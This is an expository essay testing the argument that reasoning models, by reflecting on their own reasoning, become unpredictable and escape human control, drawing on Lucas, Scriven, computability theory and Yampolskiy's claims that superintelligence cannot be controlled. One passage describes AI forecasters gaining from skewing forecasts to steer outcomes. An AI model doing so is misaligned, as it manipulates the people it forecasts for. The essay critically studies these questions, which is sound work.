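# Metacognition, Unpredictability and Control in AI Systems That Reason About Their Own Reasoning

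## The claim, and the terms it depends on

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. For example, a reader uses it when they notice that they haven't understood a paragraph and reread it more slowly. Psychologists have studied the ability in people since the 1970s, and computer scientists now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems have anything like it. Their interest has grown with reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and often stop to check earlier steps. Some people argue that a mind that can examine its own reasoning is unpredictable in a way that no algorithm can be, and that machines that do the same will therefore escape their makers' control.

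A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model is a neural network, which is a very long series of arithmetical steps. Training sets the constants in those steps, called weights, and they don't change while the model produces text. The network takes in all the text so far, both the user's request and whatever the model has already written, and calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability might fall on "Paris". A separate, much simpler step then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. Settings such as the temperature and the seed control the random draw. The program adds the new token to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces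 a token that marks the end.

A reasoning model runs the same loop, but developers have trained it to write a long chain of thought before answering, often by rewarding correct final answers to problems in mathematics and programming. The chain of thought is ordinary text, and the network uses it as input at every later step. If the model writes "that can't be right, 51 is divisible by 3", that line changes the probabilities of everything that follows, and the model may drop its approach or try the calculation another way.

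### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the claim runs like this:

1. A system that reasons about its own reasoning can change any pattern a predictor relies on, so nobody can predict it.
2. It is possible to predict an algorithm, because its program and input fix what it does.
3. Reasoning models reason about their own reasoning.
4. Nobody can control what nobody can predict.

The conclusion is that reasoning models escape deterministic control, which means fixing what a system will do by fixing its program, settings and inputs.

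The conclusion follows from premises 1, 3 and 4 alone. Premise 2 adds the contrast between minds and algorithms that makes the claim appealing, but it also creates a contradiction. A reasoning model is an algorithm by any ordinary standard, since it consists of weights, a rule for picking tokens and a loop. Premise 2 therefore implies that the model is predictable, while premises 1 and 3 imply that it is unpredictable. Anyone who wants to keep the conclusion has to give up premise 2, deny that such a model is still an algorithm, or show that its behavior depends on something besides its program and input, such as chance.

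All these ways to avoid the conclusion appear in the literature, mostly in work on other questions. No one seems to defend all four premises together. The argument combines claims that different people make separately, and several of those people would reject the rest of it.

The claim's closest precursor is J. R. Lucas's *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), which argued that the human mind is not a machine. Lucas started from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic has a formula it cannot prove, although someone outside the system can see that the formula is true. The formula refers to itself, and Lucas interpreted a machine's inability to prove it as a failure of self-consciousness. He argued that a machine can take its own performance into account only by acquiring a new part, which makes it a different machine, whereas a conscious being can reflect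 on itself without adding a part. Lucas accepted Alan Turing's suggestion that machines above some critical level of complexity might begin to have ideas of their own. He wrote that a machine would have a mind of its own when it was "no longer entirely predictable and entirely docile", but that it would then have ceased to be a machine.

Self-reflection, unpredictability and disobedience already appear together in that passage. But Lucas keeps his position consistent by defining machines so that anything unpredictable no longer counts as one, however engineers built it. He would also have denied premise 3, because he thought machines could not fully reflect on themselves. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that his case against mechanism has met numerous objections.

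The closest result to premise 1 in the scientific literature counts against premise 2. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) argues that the capacity for self-reference and recursive thought prevents a "decider" (anything that makes decisions, such as a person, a dog or a computer) from knowing its decision before it has finished deciding. This holds even for completely deterministic deciders, so a fixed program does not guarantee predictability. But the result is narrower than premise 1. Lloyd shows that any general forecasting method must fail on some decisions, though many others may be easy to predict. A theorem in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025), titled "Autonomy Implies Undecidability", is similarly limited. It states that for any agent that meets a formal definition of autonomy, there is at least one non-trivial property for which no algorithm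 can determine, from every starting state, whether the agent and its environment will ever have it. The theorem requires only one such property, so an observer might still be able to predict nearly everything else the agent does.

*Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, by Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, focuses on chance instead. Language models sometimes give different outputs under settings that should make them identical, and the paper suggests that these unrepeatable runs might be a basis for lifelike autonomy. It argues that machines that always give the same outcome under the same conditions "cannot embody self-referential autonomous systems". The paper offers this as a proposal and reports no experiment of its own. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Lloyd's result, which does not depend on chance.

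Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a shorter, popular version of premise 1 in December 2024, when he said of AI that "the more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes" (RNZ, 2024).

Premise 4 has more open supporters, and they rarely base it on self-reflection. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take, even when we know its final goals. His proof concerns superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally smart, which contradicts the definition. The proof relies only on this gap in intelligence, so it applies equally to a superintelligence that never examines its own thoughts. In *Building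 Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), Yampolskiy and the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt argue that controlling a superintelligence requires the ability to explain its choices, predict them and verify both the explanations and the predictions, and that people will have none of these abilities.

Other sources reach similar conclusions by different arguments. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes a mathematical paper, with Hector Zenil as senior author, which concludes that any generally intelligent AI will inevitably behave in ways nobody planned for, so nobody can guarantee perfect alignment with human interests. An opinion piece in Scientific American calls alignment a fool's errand because of sheer scale. A forum post, *Why humans won't control superhuman AIs*, comes closest to connecting self-reasoning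 with unpredictability and lack of control. It starts from the limits that self-reference places on an AI's understanding of its own decisions, and concludes that many aspects of AI behaviour "cannot be systematically predicted or controlled". But it reaches that conclusion using a theorem about programs in general, which also applies to programs that never reason about themselves.

### Determined, repeatable, predictable, controlled

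Much of the argument's force comes from treating these words as near-synonyms. A system is deterministic if each complete starting state allows exactly one next state, or one output. A process is random if the same starting state allows several outcomes and only probabilities determine which one occurs. Pseudo-random numbers look random, but a deterministic rule computes all of them from a single starting number, the seed.

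A process is repeatable if someone can hold fixed everything its result depends on, run it again and get the same result. It is predictable if a stated predictor, with stated information and computing time, can forecast its result. The word "unpredictable" on its own leaves out the predictor, the information and the computing time. *FlyAI* (2024), a proposal to feed a living fly's responses into a machine's decisions, mentions hackers who worked out the seeds of certain systems' random generators, and so could predict numbers that were unpredictable to everyone else. *FlyAI* treats unpredictability as a safety feature, the reverse of premise 4, because the predictor it considers is an attacker.

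To control something, in the ordinary engineering sense, is to keep it within a chosen range or bring it to a chosen state. Deterministic control is one way of doing this. The terms come apart in pairs:

| It is | but it is not | Case |
|---|---|---|
| deterministic | predictable for long | a chaotic pendulum |
| deterministic | repeatable | the weather, on classical physics: nobody can put yesterday's air back |
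| pseudo-random | random | a dice game on a computer, to anyone who has the seed |
| random | unpredictable in every respect | the average of a million coin tosses |
| repeatable | predictable in advance | a long calculation that nobody has yet run |
| repeatable | under control | a faulty program that crashes at the same line every time |
| predictable | under control | an eclipse |
| under control | deterministic or fully predictable | a room with a thermostat |

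A double pendulum is one rod swinging from the end of another. Newton's laws determine its future motion from its starting position and speed. But when it swings widely, a small error in measuring the start grows exponentially, roughly as δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt), where δ₀ is the initial error and λ is the rate of growth. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast lasts for about (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀). If the error grows tenfold every second, a measurement accurate to a thousandth of a degree gives four seconds before the error reaches ten degrees, and a measurement a thousand times finer gives seven. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) points out that forecasting the long run would require infinitely precise knowledge of the start.

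Unlike a pendulum, a computer program has a starting state that is a finite string of digits, which an engineer can copy exactly. Premise 2 draws on this, and it is right that a deterministic program with a fixed input has only one possible output. It does not follow that anyone knows the output before running the program, or can say what a slightly different input would produce. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) makes the second point about "frozen" systems, which have stopped learning. Where the training data were sparse, an almost imperceptible change in the input can produce an abrupt change in the output. A user who has seen a thousand of the program's answers may therefore still be wrong about the next one, even though the program has not changed.

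The coin shows the opposite case, in which each event is unpredictable but the total can be predicted closely. Nobody can call a fair toss correctly more than half the time on average. Over a million tosses, the expected number of heads is 500,000 and the standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × ½ × ½) = 500, so the share of heads will fall between 49.9% and 50.1% about 95% of the time. Yampolskiy concedes something similar for AI. Deep Blue's developers did not know which moves the chess computer would choose, but they could predict that it would try to win, and he grants that statistical forecasts of intelligent systems can still be better than random.

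A thermostat can control a room's temperature without predicting who will open a window or when a cold front will arrive. It measures the temperature, compares the reading with the setting and switches the heating on or off. This kind of control needs an accurate sensor, a heater powerful enough for the worst draught, and a room that cools slowly enough for the heater to catch up. If those conditions hold, it works however unpredictable the disturbances are. Premise 4 is therefore false as a general statement, though it might still be true of particular systems, such as one whose first mistake does irreversible damage, because feedback then comes too late to help.

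Deterministic control is a more demanding idea. Someone who fixes a deterministic system's program, settings and inputs also fixes what it will do, even if they don't know what that is. To get the behaviour they want this way, they also need a forecast or a trial run. Repeatability alone makes a trial run possible when no forecast is available, because they can run the system once in a safe setting, look at the result, and run it again.

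### Metacognition and its neighbours

The psychologist John Flavell set out metacognition as a field of research in 1979. In 1990 Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens gave it a structure with two levels. At the object level a person works on the task, and at the meta-level the person keeps a running picture of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow of instructions back down. A student learning vocabulary judges which words she already knows, which is monitoring, and spends her last half hour on the others, which is control. Both halves are necessary. If she realises that she is lost and reads on regardless, she has monitored without regulating anything. (Control in this sense is something a mind does to itself. The control in premise 4 is something people do to a machine.)

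The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani et al., 2026) keeps the same two parts but finds that AI researchers use the word "metacognition" loosely. Often it means only that a model reviews and revises its output. Some researchers mean a model's ability to judge its own competence from its internal representations. Others require observable signs that a model changes strategy when a task's constraints change and its performance would otherwise fall. A system could easily meet one of these standards and fail another, so whether premise 3 is true depends on which standard "reasoning about reasoning" has to meet.

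Several other ideas are often called metacognition. Self-reference is the simplest. The sentence "This sentence has five words" refers to itself, and a program can print its own code, but neither involves monitoring a thought. Introspection means gaining knowledge of one's own internal states that an outside observer of one's behaviour would lack. Metacognition does not require introspection. A student who infers from her last three test scores that she is weak at geometry, and revises accordingly, is using evidence that is also available to her teacher. Self-correction means repairing an output, which need not involve assessing how the output was produced. For example, memory chips in servers detect and reverse flipped bits.

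Metacognition is also distinct from consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to be the system. The psychological concept of metacognition overlaps with consciousness, because Liu and colleagues count "metacognitive experience", such as the feeling of knowing an answer, among the components of human metacognition. But the definition of the monitoring and control loop doesn't mention feeling, so researchers can look for the loop in a machine without first settling whether the machine feels anything. Lucas didn't separate the two. He treated the capacity to reflect on one's own performance as part of being a conscious mind, which is why he could move so quickly from a machine's trouble with a self-referring formula to its lack of self-consciousness.

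Unpredictability is not part of the definition either. Live Science's *Giving AI the ability to monitor its own thought process* describes the essence of metacognition as becoming aware that something is not working and then changing what one is doing. Whether that change makes a person harder to predict depends on what the observer knows. If a student starts checking her arithmetic, her answers may surprise someone who expects her usual mistakes, but they will be easier to predict for someone who can do the sums, because she now gets them right.

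## Whether a system can falsify predictions about itself

Premise 1 is that nobody can predict a system that reasons about its own reasoning. Philosophers examined a similar idea in the 1950s and 1960s, when they argued about whether people would be predictable in a fully deterministic world. The standard picture of such a world came from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1814 he imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and could analyse all these data. This intellect, later named Laplace's demon, would know both the past and the future with certainty. Laplace did not specify whether the demon is part of the world it predicts or whether it tells anyone its forecasts, and both details affect what it can predict.

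### Predicting oneself

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a predictor that is itself a physical machine cannot fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in his paper, two of which concern self-description. To predict itself, a machine needs a description of its present state, but writing the description changes that state, and updating the description changes the state again. The description also has to fit inside the machine. A memory of a billion bits can be in any of 2^1,000,000,000 states, and no smaller part of it has enough bits to tell them all apart. Compression helps only if the contents are regular.

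Popper's other argument uses Gödel's theorem. Someone asks the machine today whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it will then hold. Gödel showed that questions of this kind can be undecidable, and Popper inferred that today's question about the machine's future behaviour is undecidable too. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a machine that answers every mathematical question with an error message, which anyone, including the machine, could predict.

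The self-description arguments are harder to dismiss. A reviewer of Popper's later book, *The Open Universe*, in the London Review of Books thought it reasonable to claim that no calculator can predict its own future. According to *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999), Popper also argued that nobody inside the world can completely predict the growth of knowledge. Anyone who could state next year's discovery in full today would already have made it.

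But these are limits on what a machine can predict about itself. Like Lloyd's theorem about deciders, they don't prevent another, larger computer from predicting the machine, so they don't support the claim that nothing can predict it.

### A forecast that only the observer can believe

In *Man as a Mechanism*, the brain researcher Donald MacKay (1960) considered predictions made by someone else. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that a super-scientist can see everything in your brain and calculate what will happen next. The scientist writes a description of your brain on a sheet of paper and thinks about showing it to you. If the description covers the part that controls your breathing, the excitement of reading it may change how fast you breathe. The scientist can allow for this by calculating the effect in advance and writing down the rate you will reach after reading the sheet.

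MacKay argued that a scientist cannot adjust a description of your brain to allow for how reading it will change the part of your brain that takes it in. He would have to describe your brain as already in a state that only reading the description can produce. The description may be accurate while he keeps it to himself, but it would become out of date if you believed it.

MacKay took the truth to be something that anyone would be right to believe. Since you would be wrong to believe the description, he denied that it was simply true and called it "logically indeterminate" for you. Rummens and Cuypers find this notion of truth highly implausible, because it leaves statements about future human actions with no truth value. For a simpler example of the problem, suppose a note inside a sealed envelope reads "Nobody has opened this envelope". Anyone who opens the envelope and believes the note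 is mistaken, but the note was true until the envelope was opened.

MacKay's argument also allows a scientist to write down a prediction of what you will do, keep it hidden from you and check it afterwards. To escape prediction altogether, a reflective mind would have to falsify these hidden predictions as well.

### Working out the forecast and doing the opposite

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that this is possible. He began with predictions that defeat themselves without any announcement. An insurer turns down a driver with a terrible record, the driver realises that the insurer expects another accident, and he starts to drive more carefully. Scriven then imagined someone who needs no such hint, because he can work out the prediction from the same information as the predictor. His proof involves a predictor and an avoider, and it has three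 conditions:

1. The avoider chooses rationally among two or more options and is physically able to take any of them.
2. He cares more about falsifying the prediction than about which option he gets. In numbers, the bonus for a surprise is larger than the gap between his best and worst options. If the options are worth between 2 and 5 points, a bonus of 4 is enough, since even the worst option is worth 6 when nobody has predicted it.
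3. He knows what information the predictor has, and he can work out what it implies about his choice before he has to choose.

Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the avoider will take option A. By condition 3, the avoider can work this out. By condition 2, he then takes a different option, which contradicts the supposition. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or no prediction.

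The predictor gains nothing by expecting defiance and reversing the forecast, because the avoider works out whichever forecast comes last. With two options, an avoider who has worked out the forecast can make sure that it is wrong, whereas a coin toss would leave a guesser right half the time. If several people predict his choice at once, the number of options limits how many different forecasts he can falsify. With three options, he can falsify at most two.

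Scriven's avoider resembles the system in premise 1 more closely than anything in Popper or MacKay, since he escapes prediction by reasoning about his own upcoming choice. Scriven applied the proof to computers too, writing that the wish to falsify predictions is "a simple matter to program", and did not think it made minds different from machines. He thought the proof showed only that determinism does not guarantee predictability. In his view it did not refute determinism, because someone could still explain the choice exactly afterwards.

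Condition 3 is demanding, because the proof does not apply if the predictor has a fact that the avoider lacks. Scriven accepted this and advised the predictor to save the secret information for an occasion when a great deal is at stake, because using it may reveal that it exists.

Lewis and Richardson pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the condition also hides an assumption about computing time. The predictor has to work through the avoider's reasoning, which includes the avoider's attempt to work through the predictor's reasoning, so each needs more computing time if the other has more. Suppose each needs 100 more steps than the other takes. If the predictor can take x steps and the avoider y, both can finish only if x ≥ y + 100 and y ≥ x + 100. Together these give x ≥ x + 200, which is impossible.

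Under those rules, the one with more steps wins. If the predictor has a million steps and the avoider has 900,000, the avoider has to choose before he has worked out the forecast, and the forecast is right. If they swap limits, the predictor runs out of time and has to guess. So for any avoider there could be a predictor who succeeds, and for any predictor there could be an avoider who escapes. But Scriven needed a single avoider who escapes every possible predictor, so he had to assume that both can have enough time to finish. Lewis and Richardson could find no reason to accept that assumption.

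Lewis and Richardson also considered an avoider with no limit on computing, who delays his choice until he has finished calculating. But if avoiders can be unlimited, so can predictors. Either both would finish, which is the assumption in dispute, or both would calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson did not accept as possible even in principle.

Rummens and Cuypers answer that finding one avoider for each predictor is enough to show that no predictor inside the world can predict everything. That is correct, but premise 1 requires more. On this version of the argument, self-reflection protects a system only against predictors who have no extra information and too little computing time. It may not protect the system against an engineer who has a copy of it and a faster computer.

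### A program that defies its forecast

If somebody hands the avoider the forecast, he no longer needs to work it out, and computing time stops mattering. A very simple program can then do what Scriven's avoider did. In the programming language Python it takes one line:

`print(1 - int(input()))`

The program reads a forecast of its own output, either 0 or 1, and prints the other digit. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes the same device as a box with two lights, which flashes red when given the forecast "green" and green when given "red".

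This contrarian program is deterministic, so it prints 1 every time it receives a 0. It has no metacognition, because it doesn't monitor anything it does and contains no representation of itself. It would treat the digit the same way if the digit recorded whether it was raining. Yet it falsifies every forecast of its output that it receives, no matter how much the forecaster knows or how fast the forecaster's computer is.

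A program that reads a forecast of its output, 0 or 1, and outputs the other digit can falsify only the forecasts it receives. Suppose Ann types 0 while Bob watches. Bob can write "1" on a card and be right every time. Ann can also privately predict 1, since she knows how the program responds to 0, but no digit she types will match the output.

Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. In a deterministic world, the starting state fixes both the forecast P that Ann types and the program's output A. Her task adds another equation, P = A, even though both values are already fixed. Because the program makes A = 1 − P, a correct forecast would require P = 1 − P, which is false for both 0 and 1. Bob's forecast, P*, doesn't affect the output, so it can equal A.

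Rummens and Cuypers guarantee success only to a predictor outside the universe, because everything inside the universe influences everything else, if only through gravity. In practice, a predictor needs far less separation. An astronomer's calculations have no noticeable effect on Jupiter's orbit, and Bob's card has none on the program.

Laplace's demon faces the same difficulty if it lives inside the world and has to announce its forecasts. It seems that a demon with perfect information must be right, yet the box with two lights must prove it wrong. Ismael's solution is that determinism does not imply that such a demon could exist. The laws and a list of past events determine what happens next only if the list is complete, because something missing from it could interfere. No part of the world can establish that its list is complete. For example, whether a lamp is lit one second from now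 could depend on a light signal that is still 200,000 kilometres away. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres in a second, so the signal will arrive in time, but nobody standing at the lamp can know about it yet.

A computer program is simpler, because an engineer can list its whole state and all its input. But premise 2 still needs care, because it relies on a fixed input and the contrarian program's input is the forecast itself. Until somebody types a digit, the program's output is undetermined, like the value of 1 − x when x is unspecified.

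The contrarian program shows that a system can falsify forecasts without any self-reflection, as long as it has access to the forecast and a rule that reverses it. (Alan Turing used a similar reversal to prove that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever halt.) Self-reflection also doesn't guarantee that a system will falsify a forecast. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of a man who hears a prediction that he will help his neighbour mend a shed. He may think it over, find no good reason to refuse, and help as predicted.

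They suggest that people's behavior often falls between obedience and defiance. Someone might go along with a forecast until he discovers that the forecaster is using it to manipulate him, and then do the opposite. A deterministic mechanism can also follow this rule. Reflection might help an agent decide which forecasts to defy. It might also help the agent work out a forecast that nobody has revealed, within the limits that Lewis and Richardson described. Neither ability makes the agent unpredictable to everyone.

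### Forecasts that come true after publication

A forecast can be correct even if the agent sees it. Two papers from 1954 showed this for the social sciences, where publishing a forecast can change what people do. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, investigated whether a public forecast can be correct if people believe it, and Herbert Simon investigated the same question for elections. Both papers used a theorem about continuous functions to show that a correct public forecast can exist.

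Suppose an agent who sees the forecast "you will do this with probability p" then does it with probability 0.9 − 0.6p. A forecast of 0.9 lowers the probability to 0.36, and a forecast of 0.36 raises it to 0.684, so both are wrong. But the forecaster can look for a value that the agent's reaction leaves unchanged:

p = 0.9 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 0.9, and p = 0.5625.

If the forecaster publishes 0.5625, the agent acts with probability 0.5625. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. The forecaster can do this calculation in private and publish only the answer, much as MacKay's scientist did with the breathing rate.

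The exact formula doesn't matter, as long as the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the response jump. If the agent acts with probability f(p) after seeing the forecast p, the forecast is correct when the gap f(p) − p is zero. The gap can't be negative at p = 0, because f(0) is at least 0, or positive at p = 1, because f(1) is at most 1. In the example, it falls from 0.9 to −0.7. A continuous quantity can't change sign without passing through zero, so at least one forecast must be correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

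The contrarian program has no fixed point because it accepts only 0 and 1 as forecasts. It still has none if it can read p, the forecast probability of a 1, but prints 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The program's output minus p then jumps from just above 0.5 to −0.5 without ever being zero. If the program instead prints 1 with probability 1 − p, its response is continuous and the forecast 0.5 is correct, although that forecast doesn't help predict the next digit.

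Scriven claimed that an avoider can falsify statistical forecasts as easily as forecasts of single choices. In his example, someone who hears that he will choose a certain way r% of the time does so (100 − r)% of the time instead. This falsifies every forecast except 50%, an exception Scriven overlooked. To falsify that forecast too, the avoider needs a rule that makes the frequency of his choice jump at some value of r.

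Scriven's objection to Simon's result is stronger, because it gives a reason to expect jumps in real elections. Suppose 55% of voters support a candidate, but 10% of voters will desert him if a published forecast shows him winning. He gets 45% of the vote if the forecast is above 50%, and 55% if it is 50% or less, so every forecast is wrong. The jump comes at 50% because that is where the predicted winner changes. If only 3% of voters would desert him, he would still win with 52%, and a forecast of 52% would be correct.

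Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found further exceptions by continuing Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of markets under uncertainty. A statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) concludes, more optimistically, that an efficient method can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions influence what happens. This need not conflict with the contrarian program, because a forecaster can be accurate on average without getting individual cases right. Suppose a forecaster alternates between a 49% and a 51% chance that the version that switches at 0.5 will print 1. The program prints 1 after the lower forecast and 0 after the higher one. Over many runs, the forecasts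 average 50% and the program prints 1 half the time, but each forecast favors the wrong output.

Some systems have more than one fixed point. Suppose that when people expect a share p of a bank's customers to withdraw their money, the share who do so is 3p² − 2p³. A forecast of 0, ½ or 1 will then come true if people believe it, so the forecaster's choice among them helps decide whether there is a run on the bank.

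A forecaster may also have an incentive to avoid the fixed point, a problem that *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* discusses for AI systems that produce forecasts. One standard scoring rule penalizes a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When forecasts have no influence on the outcome, reporting the true probability minimizes the average penalty. For the agent who acts with probability 0.9 − 0.6p, publishing 0.5625 gives an average penalty of about 0.2461. Publishing 0.545 reduces it to about 0.2455, even though the agent then acts with probability 0.573. The lower forecast is less accurate, but it moves the agent further from even odds and so makes the outcome easier to predict. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, examine a change to training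 that removes this incentive. The training procedure treats the outcome's probability as given when it adjusts the forecast, so it can lower the penalty only by moving the forecast closer to that probability, and the adjustments stop when the two are equal.

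## What computability theory says about programs that examine themselves

Premise 2 is that algorithms are predictable, because an algorithm's program and input determine what it does. This contrasts algorithms with minds, which supposedly can't be predicted because they examine themselves. Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions programs can answer, undermines this contrast. Programs can also examine themselves, and many that never do are still hard to predict.

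### Programs that work on their own code

In 1938 the mathematician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can contain a complete description of itself without an infinite regress of descriptions within descriptions. His recursion theorem guarantees that, for any computable procedure Q that takes the text of a program and some data, there is a program p that carries out Q on p's own text and whatever data p is given. In symbols, p(y) = Q(p, y) for all data y.

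Here is a small example in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

This program prints 50, the number of characters in its two lines if the line break counts as one, without opening its own file. The first line stores a template of the whole program, with a gap, marked `%r`, where the template itself should go. In the second line, `s % s` fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, which produces the program's full text, and `len` counts the characters. The template stays finite because it contains a gap instead of a copy of itself.

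Replacing `len` in both lines with another calculation produces a program that performs that calculation on its own text. The program could, for example, check its code for errors or simulate its own first thousand steps. This is consistent with Popper's argument that a machine can't hold an up-to-date description of its own state, because that state includes memory, which changes as the program runs, while the program's text stays the same.

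Some programming languages have built-in commands for self-inspection. These commands are convenient, but they don't make any new calculation possible, because a programmer can write an interpreter for such a language in a language that lacks them.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought that a machine could help to write its own programs, predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and modify its programs after observing the results of its behaviour. He also discussed the apparent paradox of a machine changing its rules when fixed rules describe everything it will ever do. He answered that only lesser, temporary rules change, and suggested a parallel with the United States Constitution. Similarly, a reasoning model's chain of thought may switch to a new method at any point, but the weights that turn text into probabilities stay the same.

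### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program halts if it eventually stops, and some programs never do. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will halt. Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can do this. The recursion theorem makes the proof short:

1. Suppose someone has written a checker that takes the text of any program, with its input included, and always reports correctly whether the program halts.
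2. By the recursion theorem, a programmer can write a new program that obtains its own text and runs the checker on it.
3. If the checker reports that the new program halts, the program enters an endless loop. If the checker reports that it doesn't halt, the program stops immediately.
4. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

The new program works like the contrarian program, except that it calculates the forecast instead of waiting for someone to type it. Lewis and Richardson's objection about computing time doesn't apply, because the checker is supposed to finish for every program, including programs that contain the checker.

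The proof rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from finding the answer for a particular program. It's obvious, for example, that `print(1)` halts and `while True: pass` doesn't. A checker can also avoid ever being wrong if its designers let it report "don't know".

The proof uses a program that examines itself, but it can be hard to tell whether a program will halt even when it only does arithmetic and never examines itself. One example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that there is no such number, and for more than 250 years mathematicians could neither prove this nor find an exception. Throughout that time nobody could have said whether the program would halt.

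It can be hard to tell whether even a tiny program will halt. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gives examples from Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write one symbol at a time on an endless tape. One machine with only five internal states, besides the one in which it stops, halts after 47,176,870 steps. When the paper was written, researchers believed that about 40 other five-state machines would run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining five-state cases. The halting theorem allows this because the list of machines was finite.

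Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends the result from halting to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. One example is accepting exactly one input, as a program that verifies a password should. No checker can determine for every program whether it has such a property. If a checker could, then given one program with the property and one without it, we could write a third program that obtains its own text and runs the checker on it. If the checker reports that the third program has the property, the third program behaves like the one without it. Otherwise, it behaves like the one with it, so the checker is wrong in both cases.

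Rice's theorem is about behaviour, so it doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "if". It also allows tools that approve a program only when they can prove it is safe, and therefore reject some safe programs. Engineers can also restrict themselves to kinds of programs that are easier to check. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a desired property. Alfonseca and colleagues note that engineers have used it for train scheduling.

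### Knowing a decision before the decider makes it

Real decisions usually have deadlines, so it may not matter whether a program would run forever. Lloyd therefore proved a second version of his theorem about deciders, in which each decider has a limit of T steps and failing to answer in time counts as a "no". A forecaster can then always predict the decision by running a copy of the decider for T steps. Lloyd asks whether some general method could always do it faster.

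Suppose that one could. We could then number every decider and build a new decider that uses the fast method against the others. Given any decider's number, the new decider would forecast how that decider responds to its own number, then give the opposite response. If the method is fast enough, the new decider finishes within its limit, so the method should be able to forecast it as well. But when the new decider receives its own number, it gives the opposite of whatever the method forecasts for it. The method must therefore be wrong or take too long in at least one case. Lloyd adapted this argument from a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns about what computers can do in a limited time.

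A decider who wants to know her decision in advance faces the same problem. Lloyd concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself", because in general the decider would have to simulate her whole deliberation, which takes at least as many steps as deliberating.

Lloyd sometimes overstates the result, for example when he writes that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider. The theorem shows only that a general method must be slow for some decisions. If a program counts to a billion and then prints "yes", a person who reads the code can predict the output without counting. Lloyd gives a counterexample from his own life. He used to study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant for a long time and then always order the chile rellenos, and his wife knew all along what he would choose. She relied on his past orders,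 a method that worked for him but wouldn't work for every customer.

The theorem is also stated in terms of steps, and a faster computer can complete the same number of steps in less time. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates someone's brain quickly enough to reach the decision before the person does.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed a broader limit on prediction, called computational irreducibility. He argued that for many processes, the only way to find the state after n steps is to work through all n steps.

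Many processes have shortcuts. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million takes 999,999 additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the total almost at once. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) gives the example of gas planets, whose orbits astronomers can calculate without following every molecule.

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. If each cell copies its left neighbour, a million steps move the pattern a million places to the right. Wolfram's Rule 30 is only slightly more complicated. A cell becomes black if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. Starting from a single black cell, this rule produces a pattern that looks random in places, and Wolfram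 considers it a likely case of irreducibility. The cells don't examine themselves, so if he is right, self-reflection isn't necessary for this kind of unpredictability.

Wolfram offered computational irreducibility as a conjecture, and Krumm and Müller point out that his book doesn't define it exactly. According to *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011), he doesn't seem to take a position on whether no shortcuts exist or people just don't know them.

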